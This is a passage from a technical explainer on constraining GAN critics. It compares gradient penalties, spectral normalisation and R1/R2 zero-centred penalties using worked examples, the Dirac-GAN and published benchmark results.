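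Petzka and colleagues also found why the choice between the one-sided and two-sided penalties often matters little. With a weight of 5 on CIFAR-10, slopes below 1 contributed almost nothing to the two-sided penalty, so in the runs where it worked well, it behaved like the one-sided version. The one-sided penalty is easier to justify and safer at high weights, but it doesn't greatly improve the results.

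Petzka and colleagues tried enforcing the Lipschitz constraint more literally, with no gradient term. They penalised the score difference between a real and a generated sample whenever it exceeded the distance between them. This worked on toy data, but training on CIFAR-10 became very unstable.

### A soft limit on an average

A penalty is only a price, and the critic can gain by paying it. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient and Unbiased Implementation of Lipschitz Continuity in GANs*, work out how much slope it should buy. If the critic's Lipschitz constant is k, the best Wasserstein objective is k × W, where W is the distance between the two distributions. Suppose the penalty acts directly on k. The critic then maximises

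k × W − λ(k − 1)²,

and the best k is 1 + W/(2λ). For two sets of CIFAR-10 images, *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail* computed a distance of 41.21. With λ = 10, this gives a slope of about 3.1. The limit is therefore loosest early in training, when the generator is far from the data.

WGAN-GP constrains the critic's Lipschitz constant k only indirectly, because it averages the penalty over sampled points. If a critic has a slope of 1 at 63 points in a batch of 64 and a slope of 9 at the other, its average squared excess over 1 is 64/64 = 1. A critic with a slope of 2 at all 64 points has the same average. With a penalty coefficient of 10, both receive a penalty of 10, though the first is more than four times as steep at its steepest point.

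Zhou and colleagues object mainly to the opposite effect. If the steepest slope settles at 3, the averaged penalty distorts the critic by still pushing down every slope between 1 and 3, although those slopes don't affect the Lipschitz constant. Their alternative penalises only the largest gradient in the batch. With two real and two generated points in the plane, the critic oscillated under the ordinary penalty but converged to the best critic under the maximum-gradient penalty. They also trained critics to separate ten CIFAR-10 photographs from ten images of noise. Following the gradient from a noise image led to a blend of several photographs under the ordinary penalty, and to one clear photograph under the new one.

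However, the advantage disappeared when Zhou and colleagues trained complete GANs on the whole of CIFAR-10. They think that critics in realistic training never get close enough to the optimum for the distortion to matter. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* also reports little difference with the Wasserstein loss, with an FID of 18.86 for the ordinary penalty and 18.35 for the maximum-gradient version. Some runs with other losses, though, diverged under the averaged penalty and converged under the maximum-gradient one.

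Milne and Nachman (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport*, show that the effective limit also varies from place to place. For the best critic under the one-sided penalty, wherever mass has to move, they prove that

slope at x = 1 + (flow of mass through x) / (2λ × density of penalty samples at x).

The formula matches a transport problem with traffic, which penalizes moving mass through crowded places. This congestion penalty is larger where the algorithm samples few points for the gradient penalty, and the critic becomes steeper there. The result assumes a fully trained critic that can take any shape, so it describes the optimum of the loss, which a real network may not reach.

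### Whether the critic measures the Wasserstein distance

Milne and Nachman's result also settles part of a dispute about what WGAN-GP computes. The maximum of the one-sided objective is the cost of congested transport, which is strictly larger than the Wasserstein distance whenever the two distributions differ. Increasing λ can shrink the difference, but it remains positive for every finite λ.

The estimates from trained networks are off by much more. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail* tested a WGAN-GP critic on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, for which a linear program gives the exact distance of 41.21. The critic received 300,000 updates, far more than a critic gets between generator updates in practice. After division by the critic's largest measured slope, its estimate was about a tenth of the exact distance. This division can shrink the estimate a lot when the critic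 is steep in only a few places, but the duality theorem requires it. Even for a mixture of eight Gaussians in the plane, the true distance was 6.9 times the estimate at the end of training.

The generator, however, uses the critic's gradient rather than the estimate. Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022) tested the gradient separately in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* They needed pairs of distributions with a known best critic. To make each pair, they chose a 1-Lipschitz function, found the straight lines along which it falls at a rate of exactly 1, and moved each sample some distance down its line. The chosen function is then a best critic for telling the original samples from the shifted ones.

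None of the methods that Korotin and colleagues tested estimated the Wasserstein distance reliably. But on 64 by 64 pixel images of faces, the gradient of a WGAN-GP critic had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction. Clipped critics scored notably lower, and the one-sided penalty brought no major improvement. The gradient's length was less accurate than its direction. Korotin and colleagues point out that their pairs of distributions are artificial and that they did not train any generators, so the test shows only that the direction can be good.

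*Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail* also offers a reason why the more accurate estimate of the distance gave blurry faces. On average, a batch of real faces was closer to a batch containing only copies of the average face than to another batch of real faces. This is because two random batches share no photographs, and most photographs are closer, pixel by pixel, to an average face than to another person's face. A generator that minimised the exact distance between batches would therefore learn to produce blurry faces.

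So the slope limit probably matters more than the distance. In *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets*, Zhou and colleagues kept the maximum-gradient penalty and changed the loss. On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein loss gave an FID of 18.35, the original GAN's logistic loss 16.47 and an exponential loss 15.64. If estimating the Wasserstein distance were what mattered, the Wasserstein loss should have had the lowest FID, but it had the highest.

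This also casts doubt on the critic's loss as a measure of progress. Gulrajani and colleagues saw the loss converge as they trained their generator of bedroom images, but in the experiment on faces it did not fall even though the images improved.

### Peaks outside the sampled region

The penalty gives the generator a gradient it can follow between the real and generated samples. It also makes it harder for a critic that memorises a real image to build a narrow spike there, because every sampled line ends at a real image. The critic can still memorise, however. In the test on 1,000 handwritten digits, the penalised critic overfitted, as the clipped one had, and did so faster than its generator.

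The penalty leaves the critic unconstrained at points outside the lines between real and generated samples. Zhou, Shen and colleagues defend this by proving that a slope limit over the region covered by these lines is enough to make the best critic's gradients point from generated samples to their matched real samples. This is a good defense when the goal is to train a generator, because the generator needs the gradient only at its own current samples, which are endpoints of the lines.

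A policy needs the critic to be constrained beyond the sampled lines between real and generated data, because it explores. Suppose the real data are at 0, the learner is at 1, and the critic's score is −x between them. The penalty is zero, and it would still be zero if the score rose with a slope of 50 beyond 1. A policy that strayed to 1.5 would then receive a reward of 24, compared with 0 for perfect imitation. The penalty would start to act on the score there only once the policy's visits had extended the sampled lines to 1.5.

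The Wasserstein loss has another drawback for policies. Adding a constant to every score changes neither the loss nor the penalty, so training doesn't determine the overall level of the reward. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhou et al.) reports that the scores oscillated during training. A constant shift doesn't affect a generator, because it uses only the gradient. But a policy adds up its scores over an episode, so if episodes can vary in length, a positive shift rewards it for prolonging them and a negative shift rewards it for ending them early, regardless of its other behavior.

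## Spectral normalisation of every layer

Miyato and colleagues wanted a limit on the critic's slope that does not depend on which points the algorithm samples. Their method, spectral normalisation, divides each of the critic's weight matrices by its largest singular value, so that no layer can lengthen a vector. It adds no term to the loss and works with both the original GAN loss and the Wasserstein loss.

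### From one matrix to the whole critic

The bound on a clipped critic's slope, the product of its layers' largest singular values, applies here too. Write σ(W) for the largest singular value of a weight matrix W. Each layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most its own σ(W), and ReLU never increases that distance. For a critic f with L layers, therefore,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ σ(W_L) × … × σ(W₂) × σ(W₁) × ‖x − y‖.

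Replacing every W by W/σ(W) makes each factor 1, and the critic becomes 1-Lipschitz.

Let W be the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Its singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). The eigenvalues are 45 and 5, so the singular values are about 6.71 and 2.24. Spectral normalisation divides W by the larger one, giving a matrix with rows (0.447, 0) and (0.596, 0.745) and singular values 1 and 1/3. Vectors along (1, 1), which W stretched most, now keep their length, and vectors along (1, −1) shrink to a third of theirs.

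Computing all the singular values at every update would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimate the largest by power iteration. Each layer stores a vector u, random at first. At every critic update, the algorithm

1. multiplies u by Wᵀ and rescales the result to length 1, which gives v;
2. multiplies v by W and rescales the result to length 1, which gives the new u;
3. uses uᵀWv as its estimate of σ(W).

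Each pass strengthens the most-stretched direction relative to the others. In the example, starting from u = (1, 0), three passes give estimates of 5, 6.67 and 6.708, the last correct to three decimals. The algorithm makes only one pass per update, but it starts from the previous u, and the weights barely change between updates. The estimate never exceeds the true value, so any error leaves the layer's norm slightly above 1. In a CIFAR-10 critic, the normalised matrices mostly had norms between 1 and 1.05, although two late layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training.

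The critic's gradient also passes through the division by the spectral norm, which subtracts a term from the weight update. This term acts only on the direction the layer stretches most, and it is positive when scaling up the layer's outputs would improve the critic's objective. Miyato and colleagues interpret it as a self-adjusting penalty that stops a layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction.

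### A limit away from the data

Spectral normalisation limits the critic's slope at every input. WGAN-GP's penalty applies only at sampled points, and training can still make the critic steeper there if this improves the rest of the loss by more than the penalty. A critic frozen and reused as a fixed reward keeps the limit from spectral normalisation.

This matters most for a policy that explores. In the earlier example of a learner at 1 that strays to 1.5, WGAN-GP allowed a reward of 24. A 1-Lipschitz critic that scores the learner's usual position at −1 can give at most −0.5 at 1.5, which is below the data's score of 0. Beyond 2, its score could still exceed the data's.

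Spectral normalisation also leaves the smaller singular values free. Weight normalisation, an older method, rescales each row of a matrix to length 1, which fixes the sum of the squared singular values. A critic that gains from being steep therefore tends to stretch a few features and discard the rest, as it does under clipping. With spectral normalisation, discarding a feature does not let the critic stretch another one further. Miyato and colleagues found that the singular values in the first five layers of their spectrally normalised critics were spread much more broadly than under clipping or weight normalisation.

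Orthonormal regularisation, by contrast, pushes every singular value towards 1, so the critic has to use even features it should ignore. When Miyato and colleagues widened the last layers of their critic for STL-10, a dataset of varied photographs, results worsened with orthonormal regularisation but not with spectral normalisation.

### Where the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that the algorithm divides by each layer's true norm, but it usually does not do so for convolutions. A convolution applies the same small kernel to every patch of an image. Miyato and colleagues flatten the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and divide by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a single patch. Because patches overlap, each pixel contributes to several outputs, so the whole convolution can lengthen an image by a larger factor.

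For example, a 3 by 3 kernel for one channel with 1/3 in every position flattens to a row of nine numbers with Euclidean length 1, so normalisation leaves it unchanged. But when the normalised layer is applied to a uniform image of brightness 1, every output away from the edges is 9 × 1/3 = 3.

Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Fantastic Four*, prove that this is the worst case. For a kernel of height h and width w that moves one pixel at a time, the true norm is at most √(hw) times the flattened one. The exact norms they list for 17 convolutions in an image classifier are about 1.6 to 3.9 times the flattened estimates. These ratios may differ in trained critics, since the classifier had not been spectrally normalised.

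The errors multiply across layers. The standard CIFAR-10 critic of Miyato and colleagues has four 3 by 3 convolutions that move one pixel at a time. Each input value enters up to nine patches, so even after normalisation such a layer can lengthen its input by a factor of up to √9 = 3. Three more convolutions have 4 by 4 kernels and move two pixels at a time, so each value enters up to four patches and the factor is at most 2. The critic's slope is therefore only guaranteed to be at most 3⁴ × 2³ = 648, instead of 1. Unlike the limit from clipping, this one does not grow with the width of the layers, but by itself it rules out few peaks in the critic's output.

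*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) computes the exact norm of a convolution when the image wraps around at its edges. It uses a Fourier transform to split a convolution on an n by n image into n² small matrices, one per spatial frequency. The largest singular value among these matrices is the norm. In the example above, the matrix for frequency zero is the number 3. For the widest layers of the classifier, Singla and Feizi timed this calculation at almost 16 seconds and a faster exact method at about 1 second. Their upper bound, the smallest of four flattened norms multiplied by √(hw), took 0.03 seconds and was at most about 1.6 times the exact norm in every layer but the first. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) derives another bound that adds almost no computation to training.

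Even when every layer is normalised by its exact norm, some architectures can have a slope above 1. A residual block adds its input to its output, x + F(x), so if F has a slope of 1, the sum can have a slope of 2, and ten blocks can reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues point out that halving each sum restores the limit of 1. They also note that summing features over s positions can multiply the slope by √s, which is 8 for an 8 by 8 grid.

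Normalising the weight matrices does not bound the Lipschitz constant of an attention layer unless something else keeps the inputs small. An attention layer replaces each element of a sequence with a weighted average of all the elements, and the weights depend on products of the elements themselves. Suppose the elements are the numbers q, t and −t, and every weight matrix is 1, so normalisation leaves it unchanged. The new value of q is an average of q, t and −t with weights proportional to e^(q²), e^(qt) and e^(−qt). At q = 0, its slope with respect to q is (2t² + 1)/3, which is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100.

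The critic can also be much flatter than the bound allows. Suppose one layer keeps the first of two features and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 1, but together they shrink both features to a tenth. Random weights have a similar effect. A large square random matrix stretches a typical vector only about half as much as its largest singular value, so after normalisation a typical gradient halves at each layer. A ReLU that blocks half the units divides it by a further √2. After seven such layers, the slope at the start of training is about 0.0007, more than a thousand times below the limit of 1. Training can align the layers and increase the slope, because a steeper slope usually improves the critic's objective.

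### Why it stabilises training

A loose limit works better than a strict one. *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* (Lin, Sekar and Fanti, 2020) compared the flattened version with a strict one that divides each convolution by its true norm. On CIFAR-10, the strict version's gradients vanished and its images were worse. Multiplying every normalised weight by 1.75 brought the strict version's gradients and Inception score close to those of the flattened version. Over seven layers, that factor raises the permitted slope about 50 times. The critic held strictly to a slope of 1 was too flat to train the generator well, and flattening the kernel happens to set a better scale.

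Lin and colleagues explain this through LeCun initialisation, an older rule for choosing random starting weights. The rule gives each weight a variance of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to its unit, so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer. Dividing a random matrix by its largest singular value has nearly the same effect. They prove that the variance of the weights is then at most 1 divided by the larger of the matrix's two dimensions, and that for Gaussian weights it falls below this by at most a logarithmic factor. In the hidden layers of a typical image critic, the larger dimension of the flattened kernel is the number of inputs per unit, so this upper bound equals LeCun's 1/n.

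The proof covers only random weights, but in experiments the variance stayed within the bound throughout training. Without normalisation, the variance grew, the gradients shrank and the images got worse.

The same paper shows why spectral normalisation keeps gradients with respect to the weights from exploding, which a limit on the input gradient does not do. If one layer's weights are multiplied by 100 and the next layer's are divided by 100, a critic with ReLU gives every image the same score, but the gradient for the shrunken layer is 100 times larger. When every layer has a norm of at most 1, the earlier layers cannot amplify the image x, and the later layers cannot amplify the signal coming back from the output. The gradient for any one layer is then at most ‖x‖, and for all L layers together at most √L × ‖x‖. In a critic of handwritten digits, normalisation eliminated the extremely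 large gradients that some layers had without it.

Lin and colleagues used the theory to change the method. They averaged the norms from two ways of flattening the kernel and multiplied the normalised weights by a tuned constant. FID fell from 31.4 to 26.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 75.1 to 69.0 on ImageNet. Without the tuned constant, the averaged norm gave an FID of 265 on ImageNet because the gradients vanished again. The scale therefore matters a great deal, although the original method often works without tuning it. They also caution that controlling the gradients is probably not the only reason the method works.

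### The original experiments

Miyato and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 under six optimiser settings. Three settings came from earlier papers, and the other three used a learning rate of 0.001, five to ten times higher. On both datasets, WGAN-GP failed to train good generators at the high learning rates, while the performance of spectral normalisation dropped comparatively little. The FIDs below are from each method's best setting with a standard convolutional network.

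| Method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 42.6 | 64.2 |
| WGAN-GP | 40.2 | 55.1 |
| Gradient penalty with the original GAN loss | 37.7 | – |
| Weight normalisation | 34.7 | 73.4 |
| Orthonormal regularisation | 29.0 | 46.7 |
| Spectral normalisation | 29.3 | 53.1 |

The third row gives the fairer comparison with a gradient penalty, because WGAN-GP used a different loss from the other methods. Spectral normalisation still does clearly better there. Orthonormal regularisation matched spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10 and beat it on STL-10, but fell behind on both when Miyato and colleagues switched to a residual network and the hinge loss, under which raising real scores above 1 or lowering generated scores below −1 does not reduce the critic's loss. With that setup, spectral normalisation reached FIDs of 21.7 on CIFAR-10 and 40.1 on STL-10, against 23.8 and 42.4 for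 orthonormal regularisation.

The largest test used ImageNet photographs at 128 by 128 pixels, with the class label as an extra input. GANs with no normalisation or with layer normalisation collapsed early. The GAN with orthonormal regularisation stopped improving after about 20,000 updates, while the one with spectral normalisation kept improving and reached an Inception score of 21.1. Miyato and colleagues believed they were the first to produce decent images of all 1,000 classes with a single generator and critic. They did not report results for a gradient penalty in this test.

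Spectral normalisation takes less computation than WGAN-GP because it needs only two matrix-vector products per layer and no gradient with respect to the image. On CIFAR-10, training took 10 to 20 per cent longer than with weight normalisation and much less time than with WGAN-GP. On the larger STL-10 images, it took about as long as training a GAN with no normalisation.

Spectral normalisation can also work alongside a gradient penalty. Miyato and colleagues added it to a WGAN-GP critic and let each layer learn its own scale, so that the penalty controlled the overall slope. On CIFAR-10 the FID fell from 40.1 to 32.0 with the standard network, but only from 24.5 to 23.6 with a residual one. The combined critic also overfitted its training images less than one with the penalty alone, which helps against spikes on memorised examples.

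### Broader comparisons and current practice

*A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) gave each method a similar amount of tuning. It combined 24 groups of settings from earlier papers with others chosen by an automatic search, and compared the best 5 per cent of the trained models. On photographs of faces and bedrooms, both spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty beat an unconstrained critic, but neither fully removed the instability. Spectral normalisation improved the images consistently across three losses and two architectures, while the gradient penalty sometimes helped, with no clear pattern.

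Part of the difference was how much tuning each method needed. In one comparison, a practitioner would have to try at least six groups of settings to get an FID below 100 with the gradient penalty, but only two with spectral normalisation. The fixed training length may have put the penalty at a disadvantage, since Kurach and colleagues found that another 100,000 steps would probably improve its results. They recommended spectral normalisation with the original GAN's log D loss as the default, and adding a gradient penalty when there is spare computation. They suggested that the combination helps partly because spectral normalisation does not actually make a convolutional critic 1-Lipschitz.

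Whether spectral normalisation beats a gradient penalty still depends on the loss. When Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 using their own loss throughout, spectral normalisation did considerably worse, with an FID of 51.2 against 43.7, and using both gave 44.0. That loss squashes the critic's score to between 0 and 1, so a very flat critic may barely separate real from generated images, though the paper does not test this explanation. With the hinge loss, spectral normalisation beat WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 (46.9 against 60.0) but did worse on faces (19.6 against 10.3).

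The comparisons by Miyato, Kurach, Lin and their colleagues are now mainly of historical interest for image generation. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and need no critic. GANs have also changed, and R3GAN, a 2024 design that Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues describe, relies on the R1 and R2 penalties, which push the critic's slope towards zero on real and generated samples.

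## R1 and R2: pushing the slope to zero at the samples

R1 and R2 are gradient penalties that push the critic's slope towards zero, R1 at real samples and R2 at the learner's samples. Weight clipping and spectral normalisation only cap the slope, and WGAN-GP pulls it towards 1, so none of them pushes the critic to become flat once the learner matches the data. If the critic still has a slope at that point, the learner moves away from the data again. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) proposed both penalties in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* after studying a game small enough to solve by hand.

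### The Dirac-GAN

A Dirac distribution puts all its mass on one point, and in the Dirac-GAN both distributions have this form. The real data sit at 0 and the learner's only output is at θ. The critic's logit is f(x) = ψx, so the single weight ψ is also its slope. With the original GAN loss, gradient training changes the two numbers at the rates

change in θ = D(θ) × ψ

change in ψ = −D(θ) × θ,

where D(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ψθ)). (Mescheder and colleagues give ψ the opposite sign, which only reverses the direction of travel.)

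Suppose the learner starts at 1 and the critic starts flat. The critic tilts so that 0 scores above 1, and the learner moves left. The slope keeps steepening while θ is positive, so it reaches its steepest value, −1, when the learner reaches the data at 0. The learner overshoots and stops at −1, when the critic is flat again, and the same motion starts in reverse. The sum θ² + ψ² never changes, because its rate of change is 2θ × Dψ − 2ψ × Dθ = 0, so training circles the solution, θ = ψ = 0, without ever reaching it.

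Close to the solution, D is about one half, so the rates become ψ/2 and −θ/2. Their coefficients form a matrix with rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), which has eigenvalues 0.5i and −0.5i. The real part of an eigenvalue is the rate at which the distance to the solution grows, and the imaginary part is the speed of rotation, so here the parameters only rotate around the solution.

Real training takes steps of finite size h. If both networks update at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by about √(1 + h²/4), so 1,000 steps with h = 0.1 take them about 3.5 times further away. When the networks took turns updating, Mescheder and colleagues saw stable cycles with no sign of convergence. Extra critic updates do not remove the cycles, and a higher learning rate for the critic did not help either. The log D loss for the generator gives the same two eigenvalues but does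 converge in continuous time. The distance shrinks only as 1/√t, so getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as long.

When the learner is exactly at 0, real and generated samples coincide and the critic's loss is the same for every ψ, so training does not push the slope back to zero. The same can happen with image critics if real images lie on a low-dimensional surface. The loss then depends only on the scores along the surface, so a slope pointing away from it does not change the loss. Earlier work had proved that unregularised training converges near the solution when both distributions spread over the whole space. The Dirac-GAN shows that this assumption is necessary.

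### Adding a penalty on the slope

Now add (g/2)ψ² to the critic's loss. The change in ψ gains a term −gψ, the second row of the matrix becomes (−0.5, −g), and the eigenvalues are

−g/2 ± √(g²/4 − 0.25).

Every positive g makes both real parts negative, so training converges if it starts near the solution and the learning rate is small enough. The last column below gives the limit on the learning rate when both networks update together.

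| Weight g | Eigenvalues | Slowest rate of decay | Learning rate must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | 0 | never stable |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.497i | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.5, twice | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | −0.134 and −1.866 | 0.134 | 1.07 |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.975 | 0.025 | 0.2 |

At g = 1 the square root is zero and the rotation disappears. A heavier penalty slows training again. With g = 10 the slope quickly settles at about −θ/20, so the learner covers only a fortieth of its remaining distance per unit of time and needs about 92 units to get ten times closer. The reward is then very smooth but gives the learner little guidance, as happened when Lin, Sekar and Fanti held a critic strictly to a slope of 1. A weight of 1 is best in this toy game, but Mescheder and colleagues used 10 for images.

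Adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the real and generated samples has the same effect on the eigenvalues as a penalty with g = σ²/2. The effects match because researchers first derived zero-centred penalties as a way to approximate such noise with little computation. Mescheder and colleagues simplified the original penalty by dropping its weighting terms.

### Why a target slope of 1 cannot settle here

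WGAN-GP's penalty on the Dirac-GAN is (g/2)(|ψ| − 1)², where ψ is the critic's slope. When the slope is near zero, the penalty's gradient has size about g and pushes the slope further from zero. Each critic update therefore changes ψ by about g times the learning rate, however close the learner is to the data. With a weight of 10 and a learning rate of 0.01, the slope keeps jumping by about 0.1, so it cannot converge. The proof assumes a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of critic updates. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP might converge if the critic stayed exactly optimal throughout.

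The one-sided penalty of Petzka and colleagues would not solve the problem. It removes the outward push, but it is zero while the slope is below 1, so near the solution the generator and critic circle as if there were no penalty. Clipping likewise has no effect below its limit. Spectral normalisation would divide the critic's only weight by its absolute value, which would fix the slope at 1 or −1. A deep critic can be flat under any of these constraints, but none of them pushes its slope towards zero.

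### The two penalties and their convergence theorem

For a critic with logit f, the penalties are

R1 = (γ/2) × (average of ‖∇f(x)‖² over real samples)

R2 = (γ/2) × (average of ‖∇f(x)‖² over generated samples).

On the Dirac-GAN both reduce to (γ/2)ψ². For general networks, Mescheder and colleagues prove that training with either penalty converges under three assumptions:

- The generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, and at the solution the critic's logit is zero on the data and in a small region around them.
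- At a logit of zero, the loss function has a nonzero slope and negative curvature. The logistic loss qualifies, and a variant of the theorem covers the Wasserstein loss.
- Near the solution, the weights that give equivalent networks form smooth surfaces. Moving the critic's weights off their surface changes its scores or slopes on the data, and the critic can detect any change in the generator's distribution.

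If training starts close enough to such a solution and the learning rates are small enough, the distance to the set of solutions shrinks at least geometrically, whether the networks update together or in turn.

The proof uses the same idea as the toy game. Near the solution, the ordinary loss damps any change in the critic's weights that alters its scores on the data, but not a change that alters only its slopes there. R1 and R2 damp those changes too. This result holds only near a solution where the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, which no real image generator does. Mescheder and colleagues left imperfect generators and finite samples to future work.

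Their comparison of methods treats distributions that fill the space separately from the general case, in which the samples may lie on lower-dimensional surfaces. "No" in the table means that a method can fail to converge, even with small learning rates, not that it always fails.

| Method | Converges locally if distributions fill the space | Converges locally in general |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | yes | no |
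| Wasserstein GAN | no | no |
| WGAN-GP | no | no |
| DRAGAN (another penalty with a nonzero target) | yes | no |
| Noise added to all samples | yes | yes |
| Consensus optimisation (penalises both networks' weight gradients) | yes | yes |
| Earlier zero-centred penalty with weighting terms | yes | yes |
| R1 | yes | yes |
| R2 | yes | yes |

### Experiments with R1

The table is a poor guide to how well a method works in practice. On CIFAR-10, with a convolutional network and no batch normalisation, training was unstable without a penalty and stable with R1 or R2, as the theory predicts. But WGAN-GP also worked well, which surprised Mescheder and colleagues. They suggest that it may circle the solution so closely that image quality is not affected, or that it may find a different kind of solution.

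Tests on four two-dimensional datasets with six architectures showed signs of such a solution. Learners trained with R1 or R2 came slightly closer to the data than those trained with WGAN-GP or no penalty, and their critics ended up flat in a whole neighbourhood of the data. The other critics formed a hill with the data along its top. A hill can hold the learner in place without a penalty, because the slope is zero at the top and pushes the learner back if it moves away. This cannot happen in the Dirac-GAN, because its critic is linear and cannot form a hill.

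The difference matters if someone freezes the critic and reuses it as a fixed reward. A critic whose score peaks at the data still guides a new learner back to it. But when adversarial training has succeeded, a critic that R1 has flattened gives every input near the data the same score, so its reward gives a new learner no local direction.

R1 did well on large image sets. Mescheder and colleagues trained one GAN on all 1,000 ImageNet classes at 128 by 128 pixels, using residual networks with 26 layers. Without a penalty, the generator soon produced only a few kinds of image, but with R1, training was stable and the Inception score reached 30.2. Miyato and colleagues had reached 21.1 on the same task with spectral normalisation, but they used different networks, so the gap may not be due to the penalty alone. When both used the same architecture, R1 scored higher than WGAN-GP with one critic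 update per generator update. Mescheder and colleagues also used R1 to train a generator of 1,024 by 1,024 pixel faces at full resolution from the start, whereas earlier work had started with small images and added layers in stages.

### Critics that memorise their samples

The theorem is about distributions, but a critic trains on finite lists of samples. A flexible critic can separate two lists perfectly and still have zero slope at every sample. In *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) point out that this can happen even when the two distributions are identical, because the lists still have no samples in common. R1 and R2 are both zero for such a critic, even though it has learned nothing about the distributions.

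A critic with zero slope at the samples must still be steep somewhere between them if it tells real from generated. If its output differs by at least ε between a real and a generated sample, then somewhere on the line between them the slope is at least ε divided by their distance. With ε = 0.1 and a distance of 0.001, the slope reaches at least 100. As the learner improves, its samples get closer to real ones and this minimum slope grows without limit. Thanh-Tung and colleagues argue that this can cause mode collapse, because one generated sample with a very large gradient dominates the average over the batch and pulls many others towards the same real sample.

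Their remedy keeps WGAN-GP's way of choosing points, on straight lines between random pairs of real and generated samples, but changes the target to zero:

λ × (average of ‖∇D(x̃)‖²).

In the one-dimensional example, the steep critic with logit 10 − 20x has a probability D that falls from almost 1 at the data to almost 0 at the learner. The squared slope of D is below a millionth at both ends, but its average along the line is about 3.3. If D fell evenly by the same amount, the average would be 1. This average is lowest for a given total fall when the slope is even, so penalizing it discourages sudden drops. WGAN-GP's penalty also discourages sudden drops, but it is zero for a steady slope of 1. Random samples are far apart in high dimensions, so a critic with that slope can still separate every pair widely and overfit.

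This example also shows a limit of the argument, because R1 would penalise the steep critic heavily. Mescheder and colleagues apply R1 to the logit, whose slope is 20 everywhere for this critic. A critic avoids this penalty only if its logit is flat around the real samples. Flexible networks can represent such a critic, but whether training produces one depends on how long the critic trains between changes to the learner.

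The experiments support this reading. When Thanh-Tung and colleagues gave the critic five updates per generator update on handwritten digits, GANs with no penalty, a one-centred penalty or a zero-centred penalty only at the samples learned nothing in 10,000 iterations. With the zero-centred penalty along the lines, recognisable digits appeared after 1,000. On ImageNet, where the penalty at the samples already works well, the penalty along the lines still gave a consistently higher Inception score, and both scored far higher than WGAN-GP. However, the straight lines between images pass through blends that resemble neither real nor generated ones, and if λ is too large, the critic can't distinguish real images from generated ones.

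### Peaks that R1 allows

R1 makes the reward surface flat at the real samples. It doesn't limit the slope anywhere else, so unlike a Lipschitz constraint, it doesn't bound the height of narrow peaks. Suppose the real data are at x = 0 and the learner is at x = 1. A critic could give the data a score of 0 and the learner a score of −2, with zero slope at both, and still give x = 3 a score of 50. The R1 and R2 penalties would both be zero. A policy that strayed to x = 3 would receive 50 more reward than perfect imitation, whereas a spectrally normalised critic with a true slope limit of 1 could give it at most 3 more. R2 starts to act on such a peak only once the learner has begun to visit it.

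R1 can even fail to penalise a spike centred exactly on a real sample, because a smooth spike is flat at its tip. For example, the score 5 × e^(−x²/0.0002) peaks at 5 on the data point 0 and falls to about 3 at a distance of 0.01, where its slope is about 300. The slope at 0 is zero, so the R1 penalty there is zero. R1 does penalise the spike if other real samples lie on its sides, but isolated expert samples, which a critic memorises most easily, have no such neighbours.

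R1 should therefore help most with the stability of the game and least with false peaks. Stability usually matters more for image generators, and R1 became standard in the StyleGAN series of face generators. Some systems for humanoid motion control similarly penalise the critic's slope at recorded movements.

### R3GAN and the case for both penalties

The most thorough recent test of zero-centred penalties in image generation is R3GAN, by Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*. It uses a relativistic loss, under which the critic does not classify each image alone but compares a real image x with a generated one:

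critic's loss for one pair = log(1 + e^(f(G(z)) − f(x))).

The loss is small when the real image scores higher than the generated one, and the generator is trained to reverse that order. With the original loss, a generator can do well by moving all its samples just past a single boundary between real and generated images, even if the samples are all alike. Under the relativistic loss, each sample is scored against particular real images. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this removes the local minima in which the generator ignores part of the data.

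Training can fail to converge even when the loss has no bad minima. On the Dirac-GAN, the real point always scores zero, so the relativistic loss is log(1 + e^(ψθ)), the same as the original GAN loss apart from a constant. Training therefore circles the equilibrium with the same eigenvalues of ±0.5i. Huang and colleagues prove that training with the unregularised loss does not always converge, and that adding either R1 or R2 gives local convergence under assumptions similar to those of Mescheder and colleagues.

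In practice, one penalty was not enough. Huang and colleagues trained a small residual network on StackedMNIST, a set of images that combine handwritten digits in 1,000 equally common ways, and counted how many of the combinations the generator could produce. The last column shows how far the generated frequencies were from uniform, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

| Loss | Combinations produced | Divergence |
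|---|---|---|
| Original loss with R1 | training diverged | – |
| Relativistic loss with R1 | training diverged | – |
| Original loss with R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic loss with R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |

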